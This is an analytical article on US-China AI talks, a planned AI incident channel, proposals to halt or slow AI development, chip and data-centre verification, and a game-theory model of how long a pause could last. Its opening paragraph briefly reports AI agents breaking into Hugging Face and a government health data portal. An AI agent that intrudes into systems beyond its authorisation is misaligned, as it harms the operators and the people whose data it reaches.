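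Recent events suggest the channel could help the United States and China deal with incidents caused by AI agents. Over the summer, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. If something similar happened between the two countries, neither government has an obvious way to convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

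Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that before the channel could work, both countries would need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

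On 10 November Bessent said the US and China had agreed to establish a direct channel, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. Trump said it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

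The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" in Washington without saying what they would contain or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the accord in Peru, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the promise (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it is hard to know what either side thinks it promised. The Chinese account says Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for human control of AI in general (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US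 relations*, 2026).

Neither leader announced in Shenzhen that the incident channel was open, and no public sign of it had appeared by the end of November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Reuters expected tariffs and the trade truce to be the main unfinished business there.

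### The start of arms control, or the limit?

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and said that China was ready to continue it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wants the UN to have the central role. China risks little by saying so while the United States refuses to give the UN that role, so the statement is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own companies.

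Some American analysts think the United States and China can't agree on much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the limit. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, even though Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support their view, since he declared there that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

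Judgements like these can go out of date quickly. Days before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to officials seeing AI as a race with a single winner. The two leaders then agreed to hold talks, but Mehta may still have been right about how officials see the race, because nothing the two governments have agreed since would slow either side down.

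One reason for hope is that arms control has started this way before. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also limited no weapons, but the test ban followed within two months of the agreement to install it. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest deal could be a foundation for later cooperation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first emergency.

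The 1963 nuclear test ban came after eight years of talks, which weakens the comparison with AI. American and Chinese officials have had one failed round of talks on AI in Geneva and a session alongside trade talks. In that respect, AI diplomacy looks more like nuclear diplomacy in the mid-1950s, when governments had noticed the danger but had hardly begun to bargain over it.

The two governments' work on an AI incident channel is moving at about the same speed as the technology it is meant to manage. Based on the UK's measurements, open-weight models would match Mythos at hacking between August and November 2026. The governments agreed on the channel only in late September, within that window. The Moscow hotline was working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. To be as quick, the AI channel would have to open by February 2027, ten months after the alarm over Mythos.

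## How soon could an agreement to halt or slow AI be ready?

An incident channel needs little more than a secure line and agreed definitions, but an agreement to halt or slow AI also needs inspectors, lists of chips, new laws and a believable threat against anyone who breaks it. Researchers have worked out most of these parts, and they estimate that governments could start basic inspections of data centres as soon as they agreed to allow them. Devices that monitor chips without exposing companies' secrets would take another one to two years to develop, and chips that can't train new models would take one to four, but nobody can say when governments will decide to start.

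Most of these lead times come from people who campaign for an agreement or build the equipment for one, so they are probably closer to best cases than to averages.

### The parts of an agreement

The United States and China would first have to want an agreement. Each party would then declare its AI chips and data centres, and inspectors would visit to count the chips. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), and an agreement might forbid training while allowing inference. Limits on research would stop developers from reaching the same abilities with fewer chips. Finally, the parties would need some way to stop anyone who ignored the rules.

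According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks. The same brief reports that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, which should make new chips fairly easy to count. Chips already in use are harder to count because their owners have had years to move them around.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal was published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and those two countries would be its first members. Other powerful states could join the council later, but the draft keeps the number of parties that must approve changes small so that the rules can be changed quickly.

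The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models that are already well behind the leaders.

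To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody else could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in one place. If chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. The rule on chip numbers would therefore do little to stop an unapproved medium-sized run.

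The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, which is few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows.

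Enforcement would start with export controls, mainly on countries outside the agreement. If a project was clearly working towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The planned incident channel would fit an early stage, but it doesn't commit either side to a later one.

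### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a less drastic deal in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A slows AI development without stopping it. The two governments forbid the runaway acceleration that the group expects once AI systems do most AI research. Companies keep training better models in monitored data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems reach about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. The pause continues if alignment remains unsolved.

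Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two sides would account for their chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote parts of the scenario. The governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for huge data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Owners would then have to move the chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Kokotajlo gives a similar figure of about 99% for the share of compute in large data centres that governments could declare.

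The equipment for monitoring those sites doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he is not neutral. Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models, including the architecture and alignment techniques, though data centres that serve customers could keep their work private. The requirement is meant partly to let outsiders spot dangerous practices and partly to keep any country or company from getting far ahead of the others.

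If the deal collapses, Plan A would also let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so by the time the agreement failed there might be 10 or 100 times as much compute as when it began. Without this safeguard, the new race would go much faster than the old one. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the data centres could be built in third countries. In the scenario's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without bombing a great power's territory.

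It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to Plan A, and its authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, but still considers it the least bad plan he knows of.

### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading AI models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips restrict the operations that training requires, and they could also be designed to run only approved models. For about ten years, people could go on using today's AI while nobody trained anything much better.

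One kind of inference-only chip already exists. It has a particular model's design and weights built into the silicon, so it can't run any other model. In the Mint op-ed *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that few customers want such a chip while companies replace their best models every few months, but that a pause would make it a better investment. They also suggest that scientists could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed preserves.

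*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that chips that can't be used for training would take one to four years to develop. A company could restrict an existing design sooner, but DeepSeek trained a strong model on the slower chips that Nvidia made for China, so it is harder to make a chip that a determined government can't use for training.

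The old chips will still be in use when the new ones are ready. Fithian and Holliday would have inspectors check that nobody was training AI on the old chips, then phase those chips out as inference-only ones replaced them. The first years of the hardwired pause would therefore depend on the same inspections as the other two plans.

### What inspectors could do at once

Scher and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access, though other measures need research. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Inspectors would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because many small sites can now work together on one training run and a hidden site may be hard to detect.

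Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology either. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares this to inspecting nuclear power plants and banks, where inspectors can question employees and examine equipment. It argues that inspectors with enough access could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

Another quick measure is to limit the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly send each other large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a model answering questions mostly sends out text, which is very little data. Inspectors could therefore group the chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still run models for customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and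 Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

The limit on connections wouldn't be enough for every agreement. A group of 128 H100s running at half their rated speed could reach MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without using any chips outside the group. The measure better suits the hardwired pause, whose supporters mainly want to prevent training runs larger than those behind today's leading models.

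"At once" is also realistic only if trained inspectors are available. Inspectors could arrive in Syria within weeks because their organisation already existed. No similar organisation exists for AI, and inspectors would have to understand data centres well enough to notice when an operator was misleading them. A government in a hurry could make their task easier by switching off the biggest training clusters, because idle machines are easier to check than busy ones, though this would cost the owners a great deal of money.

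### What needs new hardware

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research before they could be used. Some of the most useful would let inspectors see what a chip was doing without seeing the company's code or its customers' data.

One approach puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, to compare with what the owner said the chip was running, or control which other chips the chip could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Chips that report their own location are probably further off. Servers around the world would check a chip's location by timing its answers to their signals, but a thief who extracted the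 chip's secret key could fake the answers.

Other engineers want to avoid relying on the chips. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, which MIRI also hosts, devices on the cables between servers copy some of the traffic. The data centre's owner declares the work it has done, and a separate, closed cluster repeats samples of that work to see whether the results match the copied traffic. The cluster reports in a format that both sides agreed on in advance, so the inspectors learn nothing else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that repeated calculations and physical monitoring can replace trust in either country's hardware. The designers would start with inference and audit finished models until they had a reliable way to check training.

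Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that the people building verification systems have mostly agreed on a minimum version but are not ready to install it in hundreds of data centres. Amodo, a company that makes verification tools, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China* that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so its engineers need companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Part of the engineering therefore can't be done until political decisions are made.

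Hardware that can restrict a chip, as well as report on it, is at an earlier stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for such hardware are still policy ideas that chip designers couldn't build from. This is a good reason to doubt claims that the chips themselves could soon enforce a treaty.

### Hidden chips

The most obvious objection to all three plans is that a government could sign, hide some of its chips and keep training AI in secret. Plan A assumes that both governments would try. According to Alexander, the plan's calculations show that a country using the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors had missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly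 half of which are used for AI research.

Inspectors would probably miss more than 1.5% of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all China's AI compute, which implies a total of about two million. To account for 98.5% of that total, inspectors would have to find every legal chip and more than 95% of the smuggled ones. Sales records are least useful for finding chips bought under a false name.

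This problem should shrink as China adds newer chips and the smuggled ones become a smaller share. Scher and colleagues warn, however, that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. *Additional research for Plan A* also expresses more uncertainty than a single percentage suggests. It says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

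Fithian replies that having hidden chips doesn't mean being able to use them for a large training run. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. A cheater would have to gather a similar number of chips, power them for months and convince the world that they were being used for something else. China might have smuggled in enough chips, but they are probably spread across many sites.

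Secret training is more advantageous under a complete halt than under Plan A. A hidden project with a few hundred thousand chips falls further behind every year if legal projects keep improving, but it can slowly overtake them if everybody else has stopped. MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause therefore need better chip counting than Plan A, although Plan A leaves far more compute for someone to seize if the deal fails.

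### Better algorithms and scattered training

Limits on compute also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and MIRI's agreement would let anyone train it without permission. The drop can also be sudden. The transformer cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

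This is why the draft restricts research. Those restrictions would also be the hardest part of the agreement for inspectors to check, because a researcher can think about algorithms anywhere and might need only a few chips to test a promising idea. Scher and colleagues rely on there being few qualified people and on it being difficult to keep them all quiet. That might work against a large secret programme, but it would be much less effective against a group of five.

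Critics of Plan A made a similar point in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement. One argued that public research would probably reveal a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict publication as they restrict nuclear secrets. AI Futures Project answered that Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms, but that banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, since each could then use it secretly. The first critic replied that this would be very bad, but better than letting everybody have it.

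Developers could also get around a limit on training by using more compute when they run the model, so that it can try a problem many times or reason about it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this extra compute is sometimes comparable to a small training run. The paper concludes that limits on training are still useful for picking out models to examine but can't be a complete system. Scher and colleagues agree that if anyone has already trained a dangerous model, governments must also control its use, which requires much more intrusive inspection. They want the halt to begin before then.

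Developers might also divide a training run among many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small facilities. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is meant to cover such sites, but it would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses under the agreement.

### Secrets

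A data centre holds valuable model weights, customers' private data and sometimes military work, so neither government would want foreign inspectors inside it. Coe and Vaynman found this problem throughout arms control, where the openness needed to show that a state is complying also helps its enemies.

The devices described above would give inspectors only the answer they need, though they aren't finished. Checking limits on the connections between chips would reveal almost nothing about the work done on them, and that method could be ready sooner. Plan A would make companies publish their research secrets, which would protect them from spies only by leaving less to steal. MIRI accepts that inspections might leak sensitive information but argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

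None of these replies removes the risk of letting inspectors learn where the machines are. A list of every large AI data centre would be useful to a country planning to attack them. But satellite images and electricity use already reveal the biggest sites, so the new information would matter mostly for smaller or military ones.

### Signing to slow a rival

A country that is behind in AI has a reason to sign even if it doesn't believe in the danger. Alexander includes this among China's likely motives, because a forced tie is better than losing. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead.

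Fithian and Holliday answer that the two countries don't need to trust each other or share a motive. Each would pause only as long as it could verify that the other had paused too. If the checks work, a government that signs to slow its rival has to slow down as well, and the danger falls whatever its motive.

The leader would still lose more than the follower, because the follower could make up much of its lag during a pause. Plan A accepts this deliberately, since it aims for several countries to reach similar levels of AI capability. To agree to a pause, an American president would have to fear losing control of AI more than losing a lead of several months, and Trump has shown no sign of that.

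A signatory could also use the pause to build legal data centres and power stations, then leave the agreement when it was ready. Plan A addresses this with kill switches. MIRI's draft leaves the chips intact and relies on inspectors to notice in time. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but judged the milder version easier to get. Under that version, it matters a great deal how much time the other side would have to react, which Gan's model is meant to calculate.

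### The decision to start

Politicians are discussing slower AI development more seriously than they were a year ago, but they are mostly not discussing a halt. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a competing bill that would ban superintelligence.

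The AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to start with American rules and expand them into an agreement with China, reversing the order in its own scenario. Congress could pass those rules without waiting for Beijing. Holliday thinks political willingness could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure. Some arms control agreements have also followed a shock.

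If such a shock comes, how soon an agreement could work will depend heavily on how much engineers have done beforehand. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents decide in January 2028 to limit training. If engineers start work on monitoring devices only then and need one to two years, the devices will be ready between January 2029 and January 2030, after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research. If they start in December 2026, the devices will be ready by the end of 2028 and perhaps before the presidents meet. Factories would still need time to produce the devices, and inspectors would need time to install them. The IFP, an American think tank, wants the government's AI testing centre and industry to set up a consortium to prototype and deploy verification tools. This wouldn't require any agreement with China.

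Where no researcher has given a lead time, the table's estimates are guided by how long earlier laws and export controls took. The times for inspections, devices and chips assume work starts immediately and the relevant governments cooperate.

| Component | Earliest readiness | Basis for the estimate | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | No date; 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens | AI Futures Project | Fear of falling behind a rival, and the money at stake |
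| Declaration of compute | Weeks to months after a decision, for large data centres | Sales records and the small number of big sites | Smuggled chips and secret military sites |
| Chip counting and inspections | At once, with access | Scher and Thiergart | No trained inspectorate, and fear of spying |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably months, with minor changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart | Physical access to every site |
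| Devices that check what chips are running | One to two years | Astral Codex Ten; Scher and Thiergart | Disagreement over what to check, tamper-proofing and mass production |
| Inference-only chips | One to four years, then years to replace old chips | Scher and Thiergart | Chip design, factory changes and the existing stock |
| Limits on research | Probably more than a year | The pace of past AI laws | Legislation, and the difficulty of detecting small groups |
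| Enforcement | Days or weeks for sanctions and export controls | The American chip rules | Agreement on what counts as a breach, and fear of retaliation |

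## How long could such an agreement hold?

Either party can secretly break a working pause, and this gets easier the longer the pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the Texas A&M economist Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower and calculates how long both would find it worth keeping. In the main example they would keep it for about 19 months, while Plan A calls for a five-year pause. Other assumptions give anything from no agreement to more than two and a half years, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. There is stronger reason to expect some limit, because both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so a cheater who starts later can catch up faster.

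### How a follower catches up

In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means only what it learns from the leader:

dF/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F)/φ(0) + δ × (L − F)

The capability scale runs from 0 (an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
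|---|---|---|
| t | Time in months | 0 at the start |
| L | The leader's capability | 0 at the start |
| F | The follower's capability | −0.058 at the start, which is six months behind |
| dF/dt | The follower's progress per month | 0.0076 at the start |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at the start, with help from an AI of capability 0 | 0.0016 a month |
| γ | Monthly growth rate of the follower's research capacity | 0.058, which doubles it every year |
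| φ(F)/φ(0) | How much faster research goes with an AI of capability F than with one of capability 0 | 0.87 at the start, 10 when F reaches 1 |
| δ | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 0.106 |

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI to help with the work. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. The second term is diffusion, which stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

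If the leader halts, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the follower did no research of its own, e^(−0.106 × 12), or about 28% of the gap, would be left after 12 months and about 8% after 24, and the gap would never close completely. The follower therefore needs its own research to catch up. That research supplies only 19% of the follower's progress at the start, but it doesn't slow down as the gap closes. If it stayed at its initial speed, the follower would need almost 16 months to catch up. Because it accelerates, the follower needs 12, the figure Gan chose a and δ to match.

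### Pausing alone and pausing together

In this calibration, a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower passes it. Safety research during that time lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 29%, from 80% if both countries race. If both pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. But a joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

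These low figures depend on Gan's assumption that whichever country finishes developing its AI first also ends the danger from the other, "for example through a defensive intervention". That is close to assuming a pivotal act. Without this assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate and still has to complete its own development. A pause would then help much less unless the follower also became more careful.

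### When inspections are worth their cost

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to a joint pause and keep to it. Each prefers a joint pause to a race, but would like even more to advance in secret while the other pauses. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 for each country and the value of control over the future of AI at 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

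| What the two countries do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each |
| One advances and the other never responds | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |

Each country therefore gains 1.5 from pausing together. Without inspections it would still cheat, because cheating pays more whatever the other side does.

Inspectors uncover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and each country pays 27 × m for this. The response window, w, is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly resumes development. If inspectors find the programme within that time, the other country restarts too, and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

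e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which works out as m × w ≥ 0.383. But neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The response window therefore has to be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, which is 6.89 months. With any less time, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Deterrence in this model is weak. At the minimum level of inspection, inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, so a government that cheats succeeds 68% of the time. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs its expected gains, but not one that is reckless or overconfident. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even when the conditions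 for an agreement are met, both countries may still race, because a government that expects the other to cheat will cheat as well.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, a pause freezes what the two countries' AI systems can do, but not the number of chips. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 faces the same capability gap as one that starts on the first day. But it has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, and the leader has to notice and respond within that time.

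| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough inspection | Gain from the agreement | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

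A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. Finding a secret programme after ten months is good enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 the follower would have overtaken the leader before inspectors found the programme.

### How much the date moves

Gan recalculated the result under many other assumptions, and these are some of the most informative.

| Change to the main example | Worth keeping until month |
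|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The journey from capability 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
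| The leader expects 60% of control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |

Equal safety research helps because it makes pausing together safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. Gan cuts the assumed 10% risk by about a third, the reduction from the simulated pause. The agreement then needs a response window of only 5.44 months. It would still last longer than in the main example if checking the safety work made inspections up to 27% more expensive.

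The model stops applying at month 31.8. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so from then on a cheater could not catch up before the pause ended, and there would be no point in cheating. If the pause were longer, the follower's progress equation suggests that an agreement with half-price inspections would last until about month 37.

The result depends heavily on how strong the follower is. In the main example, its own research is only as productive as that of a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That looks low for China, which has several companies not far behind the American ones. If the follower relied less on diffusion and did as much research as a country with about 7% of the leader's compute, the agreement would last eight months. At about 18%, it would last two and a half months.

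A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. An agreement between such rivals could begin if inspections cost half as much, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are equally capable, the first to cheat is ahead immediately, so how long an agreement can last depends on how big a lead the cheater needs to win. If a lead of six months at full speed is enough, no agreement is possible, but if the cheater needs a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

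### Plan A's five-year pause

None of these variations comes close to the 60 months that Plan A needs. By month 60 of a pause, the follower's progress equation gives a response window of only about one month. For the agreement to last that long, inspections would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. If compute kept growing, no inspection cost would be low enough to sustain an indefinite pause, which Plan A also allows for.

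The comparison isn't exact. Gan assumes development freezes when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A would pause it at about the level of the best human experts, where AI would make a cheater's research up to ten times as fast. That would shorten the window further. But in Gan's model the secret programme's research capacity grows with the country's compute. Plan A's inspectors would count new chips as they left the factory, so a hidden project would have trouble getting more. If its stock of chips stayed fixed, the window would shrink much more slowly.

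*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that even one of the plan's co-authors sees about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a five-year pause would have about a 70% chance of surviving. The post's writer, another co-author, sees a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, and thinks that a collapse of the deal is the bigger and more underrated danger.

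A temporary pause also delays AI development by less than its own length. In Gan's model, going from capability 0 to 1 takes 18 months without a pause but only six and a half months after a 24-month pause, because there is 16 times as much compute by then. The 24-month pause therefore delays reaching capability 1 by only about 12 months, and an 18.9-month pause delays it by about nine.

The AI Futures Project calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder", but still thinks international agreements could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year from American rules alone. How bad the problem is depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the problem hardly matters to someone who thinks AI will almost certainly cause extinction. But if the risk without a pause was 10% because a shortage of compute was holding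 back runaway progress, a failed pause could make things much worse.

### How far to trust the numbers

The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says all the output was checked. The main results follow from the equations, so the more serious doubts are about their inputs. Gan describes the payoffs and the cost of inspections as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

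The risks in the agreement game are also milder than those in the model of AI development. In the development model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear getting caught. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried only a 25% risk, the threat would be believable from the start, but the agreement would be worth so little that it would last only until month 0.1. With the development model's risks, the agreement therefore does worse than in the main example whether the danger is high or low.

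The model's price for inspections also covers only resources. It leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman found is a main reason states refuse inspections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the same complaint about Plan A, where each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. In Gan's example, inspections cost 27 per unit, and an agreement can't start if they cost more than 47. There would be no agreement if a government considered exposing its secrets as bad as paying three-quarters more for inspections.

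Other assumptions probably make the agreement look weaker than it would be. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example as a weapon. Gan also looks at one round of decisions at a time, and countries that expect to renew a deal repeatedly have more reason to keep it.

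In every variation that starts with a response window, the window is shorter after 24 months. The speed of AI progress during the takeoff barely changes the date. The price of inspections, the follower's own research and the governments' stakes change it enormously, and nobody has measured them well. So it is reasonable to believe that a pause gets harder to sustain if compute keeps growing, but not that it would last 19 months.

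### Buying more time

The most direct remedy is to stop compute from growing. Gan doesn't report a run with frozen compute, but growth in research capacity is the only thing in the follower's equation that makes a follower who starts later progress faster. Without that growth, a six-month lag would give a response window of about 15 months in the fifth year as well as the first. Better algorithms could still shorten the window, so the agreement would have to limit research too.

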